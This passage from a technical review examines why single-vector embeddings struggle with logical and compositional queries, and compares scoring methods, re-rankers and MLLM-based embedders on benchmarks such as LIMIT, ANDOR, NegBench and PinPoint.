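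But the size of the vectors can't be the main reason. When Weller and colleagues fitted the vectors directly to the test answers, without an encoder, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. Archish S and colleagues note that the polynomial construction needs only five dimensions for the whole benchmark. They also describe a simple encoder that assigns a random vector to each thing a person can like, then embeds a document as the sum of the vectors for the things it mentions, rescaled to length one.

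By a rough calculation, with 48 things per document and 1,024 dimensions, that would put a relevant document in the top ten about 86% of the time. The thing in the query adds 1/√48, or 0.144, to a relevant document's score, while the scores of irrelevant documents vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√1,024, or 0.031. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a trained model with 1,024 dimensions, had a recall@10 of 1.2%.

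Fine-tuning has had mixed results. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar queries about other things, its recall@10 never rose above 2.8%, but when they trained it on the test queries themselves, it reached at least 98%. Archish S and colleagues split LIMIT's own queries into training and test sets, and raised the recall@10 of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on the test set to 40%.

Much of that gain may come from learning which 46 documents are ever correct answers. The fine-tuned model's recall@50 was 100%, as it would be if the model always ranked those 46 first. Ranking them first in random order would already give a recall@10 of 22%. Training on queries that name two things did better, with a recall@10 of 57%.

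Fine-tuning also made the single-vector model worse at ordinary search. Its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a large web search benchmark, fell from 63% to 38%. Fine-tuning a model that stores one vector per word piece raised its recall@10 on LIMIT from 39% to at least 98%, while its MS MARCO score fell by only about one point.

### Good query vectors that encoders don't find

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, measured the gap between real query encoders and the best query vectors they could find on 20 text search datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query, searched for the vector that best ranked the correct documents first.

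On nearly every dataset, there were query vectors that would give a recall of 95% or more, even with the 768-dimensional vectors of a small, older model. The trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% recall and often stayed below 25%. High achievable recall is expected for queries with one correct document, since that document's own vector can always serve as the query vector, but many of the queries had several correct documents.

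Fine-tuning fit the models to the training queries but helped little on new ones. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, the larger of two fine-tuned models had a recall of 98% on the training queries and 25% on new queries. On LIMIT, the same model's recall was 100% on the training queries and 6.8% on new ones, even though all the correct documents had appeared in training.

Wikum and colleagues also prove that a good query encoder can be hard to find even when a small one exists. In their artificial task, changing one word of a query can change the correct documents completely. A small neural network could answer every query correctly, but any learning method that relies on averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, ordinary gradient-based training is such a method. The task is a worst case, so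 the theorem doesn't show that this difficulty is why encoders fail on real queries.

### Queries that combine "and" with "or"

Some queries are harder for a single vector because of their logic. Take "a cat or a dog, with a sofa or a chair". A photo of a cat and a sofa is correct, and so is one of a dog and a chair. A photo of a cat and a dog is wrong, and so is one of a sofa and a chair. If each photo's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, and all four sums have the same length, then

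s(cat, sofa) + s(dog, chair) = s(cat, dog) + s(sofa, chair)

because both sides add up the same four terms. The two correct photos can't both outscore the two wrong ones, however many dimensions the vectors have. Extra dimensions for combinations of objects would solve this, as the third dimension did for the cats and dogs on sofas and lawns. The difficulty is how many of them longer queries need.

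*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) studies queries that join m clauses with "and", where each clause lists 4m² alternatives joined with "or". It proves that single vectors need a dimension that grows exponentially with m to rank every relevant item above every irrelevant one. Sets of vectors can do this with storage that grows only like m⁶.

The score for two sets of vectors is the average, over the query vectors, of each one's largest dot product with any of the item's vectors. In the proof, each clause has one query vector and each yes-or-no feature of an item has one item vector. A clause contributes 1/√L if any of its L alternatives is met and 0 otherwise, so the maximum acts as "or". The average acts as "and" because each clause is all or nothing, so the average reaches 1/√L only if every clause is met. This doesn't carry over to photos, where evidence comes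 in degrees and strong evidence of soccer can offset weak evidence of a child.

The theorem's smallest case, with two clauses, has about 772 million features, and the collection contains every possible combination of them. In the multi-vector construction, each item would need about 772 million vectors, each with 772 million numbers.

*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) and *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings …* (Jayaram and colleagues, 2026) examine the dimension that single vectors need to approximate multi-vector scores. Search has a less strict requirement, since it only needs the right order. Agarwal and colleagues show that single vectors of modest size can rank the items correctly in the hard case behind the earlier work.

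### ANDOR

Agarwal and colleagues also built ANDOR, a benchmark of 50,000 products represented by text descriptions, not images. There are 20 categories, such as colour, material and fit, with 20 possible values each. A query names seven to nine categories and lists several acceptable values for each, and a product is relevant only if it has an acceptable value in every named category. Each test query has two relevant products, and more than half of the products in the collection fail a query in only one category.

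The table shows how many times higher the multi-vector model's recall was than each single-vector model's. The multi-vector model is GTE-ModernColBERT in every row except the last, which compares two jointly trained outputs of Jina Embeddings v4.

| Single-vector model | Recall@2 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere Embed v4, before fine-tuning | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, before fine-tuning | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
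| Snowflake Arctic Embed, before fine-tuning | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large, before fine-tuning | 17.6 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed, after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Jina Embeddings v4, after fine-tuning | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Fine-tuning raised Jina's single-vector recall@2 roughly eightfold, judging by the paper's figures, although the abstract describes the single-vector models' gains as marginal. The same model's multi-vector output still found about twice as many correct products in its top two results.

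The Jina comparison shows that training makes better use of the multi-vector output than of the single vector, but it doesn't show that good single vectors don't exist. Agarwal and colleagues take it as their strongest evidence of a fundamental gap in what the two kinds of representation can express, but they also note that with two relevant products per query, the polynomial construction needs only five dimensions. The multi-vector output is also larger. It stores 128 numbers per word piece, so a product with 39 listed values takes up at least about 5,000 numbers, compared with 2,048 for the single vector.

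### Worst cases and ordinary image searches

The proved limits apply when a search engine must return every possible set of results with a clear margin, or follow long combinations of "and" and "or" without error. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the exponential gap remains if a few errors are acceptable.

Most of the image queries that CLIP gets wrong are much simpler. Suppose each object has its own dimension, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For "a car and a traffic light", the two numbers add up to 2 for photos with both objects and at most 1 for the rest. For "a car and no traffic light", a negative weight on traffic lights separates the right photos from the others, as in the example of the cat without a dog. Attribute binding also needs dimensions for combinations, as in the five-dimensional example. In a real embedding, rescaling to length one and differences in object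 size complicate this, but no theorem here rules out good vectors for such queries.

For these queries, the open problem is therefore how to train the image encoder to record the relevant details and the text encoder to weight them correctly for new queries. LIMIT, ANDOR and the 20 datasets of Wikum and colleagues all consist of text, so the gap between possible and learned vectors could be larger or smaller for photographs.

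## Scoring methods that go beyond one cosine

A search engine can improve retrieval with existing encoders by computing more than one cosine per image. The methods below differ in how finely they compare the query with the image, and finer comparisons take more storage or computation.

| Method | Stored for each image | Work for each image at search time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain cosine | one vector | one dot product |
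| Concept scores | one vector | one dot product for the query and one for each concept |
| Late interaction | one vector per image patch | one dot product for each pair of word and patch |
| Re-ranker | the image itself | one run of a large model |

### Scoring each concept separately

Alshehri and colleagues propose logic-constrained score editing (LCSE), which leaves CLIP's weights and the stored image vectors unchanged. A language model splits the query into concepts, marks each one as wanted or unwanted, and identifies the operator that joins them, such as "and". CLIP scores the image against each concept, and LCSE applies the logic to those scores:

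1. It converts each concept's cosine s into a value p between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the concept is present: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−30(s − 0.22))). A cosine of 0.22 gives 0.5.
2. For an unwanted concept, it replaces p with 1 − p.
3. It combines the values into one number L. For "and" it uses the harmonic mean, and for "or" a power mean with an exponent of 10, which is close to the maximum.
4. It also takes the plain average M of the original p values, which stands for the way CLIP's cosine already combines the concepts.

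The final score adds the difference between L and M to the ordinary cosine:

score = s(query) + [ logit(L) − logit(M) ] / 30, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

If a query contains no logical operator, L equals M and the score is the ordinary cosine. The constants 0.22 and 30 are for CLIP; SigLIP 2 needs 0.05 instead of 0.22. Alshehri and colleagues fitted the CLIP constants on COCO training photographs and found that about 50 labelled images were enough to recover the 0.22.

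Here is the method on the query "umbrella and no person", with invented cosines.

| Image | Cosine with the query | Umbrella: cosine, p | Person: cosine, p | L | M | LCSE score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umbrella on an empty beach | 0.26 | 0.27, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Woman under an umbrella | 0.29 | 0.26, 0.77 | 0.25, 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Beach umbrella, person far off | 0.29 | 0.27, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

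For the empty beach, L is the harmonic mean of 0.82 and 1 − 0.23. The plain cosine ranks the woman above the empty beach, and LCSE reverses that order. But LCSE puts the third image first, because CLIP hardly detects the distant person.

For a query that only says "no X", the correction simplifies to −2(s_X − 0.22). If t is the query's embedding and t_X is the concept's, the score is then the dot product of the image vector with t − 2t_X, plus a constant. A single query vector would therefore give the same ranking, and an ordinary index could search with it. Only when LCSE has to combine several concepts can it do something a single vector can't.

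On FACTOR-Bench, where the model picks the caption that fits a photo, LCSE raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5%. The best fine-tuned model, NegationCLIP, scored 73.2%. LCSE raised SigLIP 2's accuracy from 65.0% to 90.7%. For captions of the form "A but not B", like the umbrella query, LCSE raised CLIP's accuracy from 66.0% to 82.8%.

The gains in image search were smaller. Recall@5 on NegBench's negated COCO queries rose from 48.0% to 50.8%, in a gallery with few confusing images. Ordinary search barely changed (55.2% against 55.3%). Alshehri and colleagues also tried ranking photos for "no X" by 1 − p alone, which uses CLIP's ability to detect single objects and reverses the order. A photo without X then outscored a photo with it 88.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for CLIP's cosine.

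Keeping the ordinary cosine in the formula matters because concept scores leave out the setting and everything else the parser doesn't list. A version that used only the concept scores did better on FACTOR-Bench (89.4%), but its recall@5 on the negated searches was 34.5%.

The method depends on the parser and on how well CLIP detects each concept. It scored 85.5% with the correct parses that the benchmark supplies and 85.2% with parses by GPT-4.1-mini. But FACTOR-Bench's captions follow short templates, and a searcher's own words can be harder to split into concepts. For example, "a woman carrying bananas" could be one concept or two. If the parser misses an operator, the score falls back to the ordinary cosine.

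To measure the effect of detection, Alshehri and colleagues grouped the test cases by CLIP's AUC on the concept it detects least reliably in each case. LCSE was right 90.4% of the time when that AUC was above 0.90 and 76.0% of the time when it was below 0.75. The benchmark leaves out "person" because people appear in so many photographs, and it drops images where an object detector disagrees with COCO's labels. Both choices probably make its objects easier to detect than those in the umbrella example.

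LCSE doesn't address binding either. For "a red cube and a blue ball", it would use separate CLIP scores for "red cube" and "blue ball", and each of those scores has the weakness that LCSE is meant to work around.

The extra computation is small. Searching 500,000 images took 3.18 milliseconds per query instead of 3.05, not counting the parser.

### A penalty taken from the image

Know-Thy-Not, the method of Kim and colleagues, handles only exclusions. A grammar parser finds the excluded object, and the method removes that object's direction from the query vector. It then subtracts a penalty that depends on how strongly the image itself matches the excluded object. With one wanted object, the formula reduces to

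score = v · t̃ − w [ σ(50(s_x − s_w)) − 0.25 ]

Here t̃ is the corrected query vector, s_x and s_w are the image's cosines with the excluded and wanted objects, respectively, and σ is the same S-shaped function that LCSE uses in its first step. Comparing the two cosines within one image helps with images that score high for every text. The penalty is largest when the image matches the excluded object better than the wanted one.

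On COCO-Confusion, whose galleries contain many confusing images, the method raised the mean average precision of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 63.2% to 82.8%. Correcting only the query vector raised it to 73.2%. With two wanted objects and one excluded, the method raised it from 60.5% to 75.2%, and correcting only the query vector raised it to 70.8%.

Kim and colleagues set the weight w to 1/√N for a gallery of N images, which is a problem for larger collections because the penalty shrinks. Suppose a photo with a car and a traffic light scores 0.24 for "car" and 0.22 for "traffic light", while a photo with only the car scores 0.25 and 0.14. The first photo's penalty is larger by 0.026 in a gallery of 100 images, by 0.004 in one of 5,000, and by 0.0003 in one of a million. Adding unrelated images to a collection could make the photo with the traffic light rank first again. The COCO-Confusion galleries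 hold only 50 to 100 images each. In NegBench's gallery of 5,000, recall@5 on negated queries rose from 57.9% to 62.0%.

LCSE and Know-Thy-Not were both tested on NegBench's four-way COCO questions, using SigLIP 2 models with almost the same baseline scores (27.2% and 27.1%). LCSE reached 65.2% and Know-Thy-Not 78.5%, but Know-Thy-Not has no rule for "or".

### Comparing words with patches

Late interaction keeps one vector for each word piece of the query and one for each patch of the image. The usual scoring rule, MaxSim, finds the best-matching patch for each word and adds up those matches:

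MaxSim = Σ over words w of the largest value of (w · p) over all patches p

MaxSim helps with small objects. In the earlier toy example, a motorcycle close-up outscored the café photo for "a car". Under MaxSim, the best patch of the car in the café photo scores 1.00 with the query, against 0.80 for the best motorcycle patch.

Whether a sum of best matches enforces binding, so that each color must go with the right object, depends on the vectors. For example, the vectors for the query "red cube and blue ball" could have one dimension each for red, blue, cube and ball, in that order. One image has a patch for a red cube, (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), and a patch for a blue ball, (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). A second image has a blue cube and a red ball. The table gives each image's MaxSim score over the four content words.

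| Word vectors | Red cube, blue ball | Blue cube, red ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each word alone, such as "red" = (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Each word mixed with its partner, such as "red" = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) | 3.96 | 2.26 |

In the first row, "red" matches a red patch in both images and "cube" matches a cube patch in both, so the scores tie. In the second row, the vector for "red" also contains some "cube", and only the first image has a patch that matches both. MaxSim separates the two images only if the text encoder mixes each colour with the right noun and the patch vectors record colour and shape together. Adding up the patch vectors would give the same single vector for both images, so no query could separate them.

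MaxSim's score also does not depend on where the best patch is, so swapping the positions of the cube and the ball doesn't change it unless the patch vectors record position. Exclusions such as "no dog" are harder still. If "no dog" produced a vector pointing away from "dog", MaxSim would score a photo by its least dog-like patch, and nearly every photo has a patch unlike a dog, even if there is a dog in the corner. An exclusion requires every patch to be free of dogs, but MaxSim only checks for a match somewhere in the photo. Patch vectors that carry information about the whole scene could reduce this problem.

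Miranda and colleagues got a large gain on colour swaps by matching phrases with crops, which also suggests that comparing pieces helps with binding. However, their method needs 270 vectors per image.

The main drawback of comparing every word piece with every image patch is storage. CLIP ViT-L/14 divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches. At 128 numbers per patch and two bytes per number, a million images take up about 66 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 gigabytes for one 768-dimensional vector per image. Scoring also takes more computation, since a query of eight word pieces needs 262,144 multiplications per image instead of 768.

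CLIP's patch vectors are a poor basis for MaxSim because training compared only the summary vectors. *Is CLIP ideal?* reports that words for an object tend to have *low* similarity with the patches that show it. Late interaction therefore needs its own training, and the training data matter too. *Learning from Failures* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models on MMEB-V2, a benchmark of image, video and document tasks. ColPali, a late-interaction model trained on document pages, scored 48.1 on image retrieval, while GME, a single-vector model of similar size, scored 66.9. On documents the two were nearly equal (71.0 and 72.7).

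### A small network over the similarity map

*Is CLIP ideal?* proposes dense cosine similarity maps (DCSM), which use CLIP's patch vectors unchanged. The method computes a grid of cosines, with a row for each word piece and a column for each patch. It replaces the rows for expressions such as "left of" with fixed random patterns, one for each expression. A small two-layer convolutional network then turns the grid into a score. Since the grid keeps the order of words and patches, the network can use position, which MaxSim discards, and it can learn that low similarity marks an object's location.

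Training used about 20,000 examples, each including a wrong caption and a wrong image. The table gives the percentage of test items for which the version trained on COCO photographs chose the correct caption.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DCSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding in rendered scenes (CLEVR) | 25 | 20.2 | 39.9 |
| Colours of natural objects | 50 | 63.1 | 95.7 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
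| What'sUp, spatial relations | 25 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| NegBench, COCO questions | 25 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

DCSM improves on CLIP most clearly in spatial relations, where it scores twice as high. But when Alshehri and colleagues independently tested it on ordinary search, it did much worse than CLIP. Its recall@5 on COCO captions was 34.6%, against 55.3% for a smaller CLIP model, and on negated queries it was 21.8%, against 48.0%. It also scored lower on FACTOR-Bench (53.6% against 58.3%).

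DCSM's network, trained on 20,000 mostly templated captions, apparently doesn't generalise well to free text. *Is CLIP ideal?* notes that long sentences remain a bottleneck, and on SugarCrepe's object swaps DCSM gained 3.6 points over CLIP only after a language model had simplified the captions. The network also has to run on the grid of every candidate, so an ordinary vector index can't do the search. DCSM is better suited to a shortlist, although its losses in ordinary search make it risky there too.

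### Re-rankers

A re-ranker takes the query and one image as joint input, so its processing of the image can depend on details in the query, such as the small car or the colour of the cube. Like cross-attention models, it is too slow to run on a whole gallery, so search systems apply it only to the top results of a faster method.

Mortaheb and colleagues tested their relevance model as a re-ranker, using 1,000 questions and 1,281 COCO images. CLIP retrieved a shortlist, the model re-scored it, and the system kept up to five images. They measured the average relevance score of the images it kept.

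| Procedure | Rise in measured relevance | Search time compared with CLIP alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-rank CLIP's top 10 | about 71% | 1.27 times |
| Re-rank CLIP's top 20 | about 85% | 1.55 times |
| Score all 1,281 images | almost 100% | 35 times |

These gains are weak evidence of real relevance, because the same model ranked and graded the images. Keeping the images with the highest scores raises the average score even if the scores mean nothing. If the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping the best five of 20 would raise the average from 0.50 to 0.86, a rise of 71%. Mortaheb and colleagues also report better answers from the language models that received the images, but that measure also includes the relevance score. Their earlier finding that the model agrees with people in 88% of cases is better evidence that re-ranking helps, although it doesn't show how much.

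Mahadev and colleagues provide an independent test on PinPoint, whose queries combine a picture with an instruction. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose MLLM, without further training. For each candidate, the prompt asks whether the image is relevant and allows only "yes" or "no", and the score is

P(relevant) = σ( logit of "yes" − logit of "no" )

Three other MLLMs and human raters had labelled the images, so the re-ranker did not grade itself. The table shows results in per cent.

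| First search | mAP@10, before | mAP@10, after | Wrong images in the top ten, before | Wrong images in the top ten, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta CLIP 2, picture and instruction | 4.4 | 8.7 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| MMRet-CLIP-L | 17.8 | 23.6 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| Target description by GPT-5, then Meta CLIP 2 | 26.6 | 27.2 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| MMRet-MLLM-S1 | 22.4 | 29.0 | 9.1 | 5.6 |

Re-ranking improved every system on both measures. It also widened the gap between the best and worst phrasing of a query, for example from 16.2 to 19.1 points for MMRet-MLLM-S1. Mahadev and colleagues treat the wider gap as a loss of robustness, but the score grew proportionally more than the gap for three of the four systems.

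The re-ranker took about 120 milliseconds per candidate on one graphics card, so a shortlist of 20 would take about 2.4 seconds if the card processed the images one at a time. The embedding searches took 0.02 to 0.15 seconds per query. The 1.55-fold run time that Mortaheb and colleagues report therefore depends on their models and hardware.

Re-rankers also make mistakes. At the error rates Beňová and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-VL, filtering a shortlist of two correct and 18 wrong images would keep about 1.5 correct images and three wrong ones. Sorting by the probability of "yes" can work better than filtering, since the correct images may still come first.

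### Embedders built on multimodal language models

An MLLM can also produce the vectors for the first search. It takes a text or an image and usually uses its hidden state at the last position as the embedding. The engine still compares the two vectors with one cosine, and it runs the MLLM only once per image, unless the image vector depends on a prompt.

In August 2026, *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* compared two embedders, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 (released in March 2026) and Amazon's Nova 2 Multimodal Embeddings, with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the 1,000 queries was a Flickr30k caption with 25 candidate images, one of them correct. The other 24 were the images whose captions a separate text encoder scored as closest to the query. The language models received all 25 images in one prompt, in random order,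 and returned a ranking.

| System | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Time to rank, 1,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 80.4% | 92.1% | 0.66 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 90.3% | 9,415 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9% | 91.5% | 6,100 seconds |
| Nova 2 | 67.3% | 84.4% | 1.16 seconds |

The differences among the first three systems were not statistically significant. Nova 2 was clearly behind, but it ran in a general-purpose mode rather than the image-retrieval mode Amazon also offers.

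The times exaggerate the embedders' speed because they leave out the embedding of the queries. Embedding a query took about 2.0 seconds with Gemini Embedding 2, and a live search engine can't do it in advance, so a new query would take about that long, compared with six to nine seconds for the language models. The difference grows with the gallery, since the embedder can compare the query with millions of stored vectors, but millions of images won't fit in a prompt.

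Equal scores don't show that one cosine is as good as joint reading. Some captions fit several of the 25 pictures, which limits what any system can score. Gemini Embedding 2 and GPT-4.1 both missed the labelled image for 123 of the 1,000 queries. Choosing the candidates by caption similarity may favour embedders. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the comparison understates what newer language models can do.

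It tests neither binding nor negation, because the captions describe ordinary scenes and the candidates are merely similar scenes. The closest evidence on MLLM-based embedders comes from tests with deliberate near misses. On PinPoint, re-ranking removed more than a third of the labelled wrong images from MMRet-MLLM-S1's top ten. Sun and colleagues built their own embedder on Qwen3-VL and trained it on hard negatives, which raised its average MMEB-V2 score only from 62.6 to 63.5. The score rose to 69.9 when a second model examined the embedder's first results, so the images still contained much of the information the embedder had missed.

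### What the first search has to keep

A re-ranker can't recover an image that is missing from its shortlist. If the first search finds a correct image among its top K results for a share R of queries, and the re-ranker puts a correct image first in a share q of those cases, then

recall@1 after re-ranking = R × q

and the result can't exceed R. The first search can therefore get the order wrong as long as the correct image is somewhere in the top K, and its recall@K matters more than its recall@1.

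Chen, Xu and colleagues reached this limit in *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (2024), where they fine-tuned MLLMs to re-rank the top 20 images for questions from MultimodalQA. With CLIP as the first search, recall@1 rose from 84.8% to 98.3%, exactly CLIP's recall@20. With a weaker first search, the same re-ranker's recall@1, recall@5 and recall@10 were all 88.7%. The re-rankers also received each image's caption, which often named the place or object in question, so some of the gain came from text that CLIP's image vectors didn't contain. Without fine-tuning, the MLLMs of that time made CLIP's ranking worse; LLaVA-1.5 lowered recall@1 to 72.6%.

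PinPoint shows the same dependence with a newer model. The same re-ranker reached an mAP@10 of 29.0% when re-ranking results from MMRet-MLLM-S1 and 8.7% when re-ranking those from Meta CLIP 2.

For some queries, the first search fails badly even in a small gallery. On COCO-Facet's weather queries, a perfect re-ranker given the top five results from VLM2Vec's ordinary vectors could score at most 19.2%.

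A query that excludes an object can fill the shortlist with wrong images. If the query is "a car but no traffic light" and the collection holds thousands of street photos with both, an encoder that scores images higher for containing a traffic light may return a shortlist of 20 images that all contain one. The re-ranker then has no correct image to promote. Searching for "a car" first and leaving the exclusion to the re-ranker should avoid this, because photos without a traffic light then score about as high as photos with one.

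A system can also search again. Sun and colleagues add a second model, the adviser, which examines the embedder's first five results. If the adviser judges that one of them matches, it reorders them. Otherwise it describes the details that the embedder confused and adds this description to the query, and the embedder searches the whole collection again. The stored vectors stay the same. The table gives average scores on MMEB-V2.

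| Strategy | Image tasks | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First search only | 69.6 | 63.5 |
| Always re-rank | 72.6 | 69.1 |
| Always search again | 73.0 | 69.0 |
| Adviser chooses | 73.4 | 69.9 |
| Better of the two for every query | 75.8 | 72.2 |

Searching again helped about as much as re-ranking. The last row gives the score if the better option were always chosen. The gap between it and the row above reflects how often the adviser picks the worse one, for example by reordering a list that contains no match. Showing the adviser seven results instead of five raised the overall score to 70.5, as did running the whole procedure a second time.
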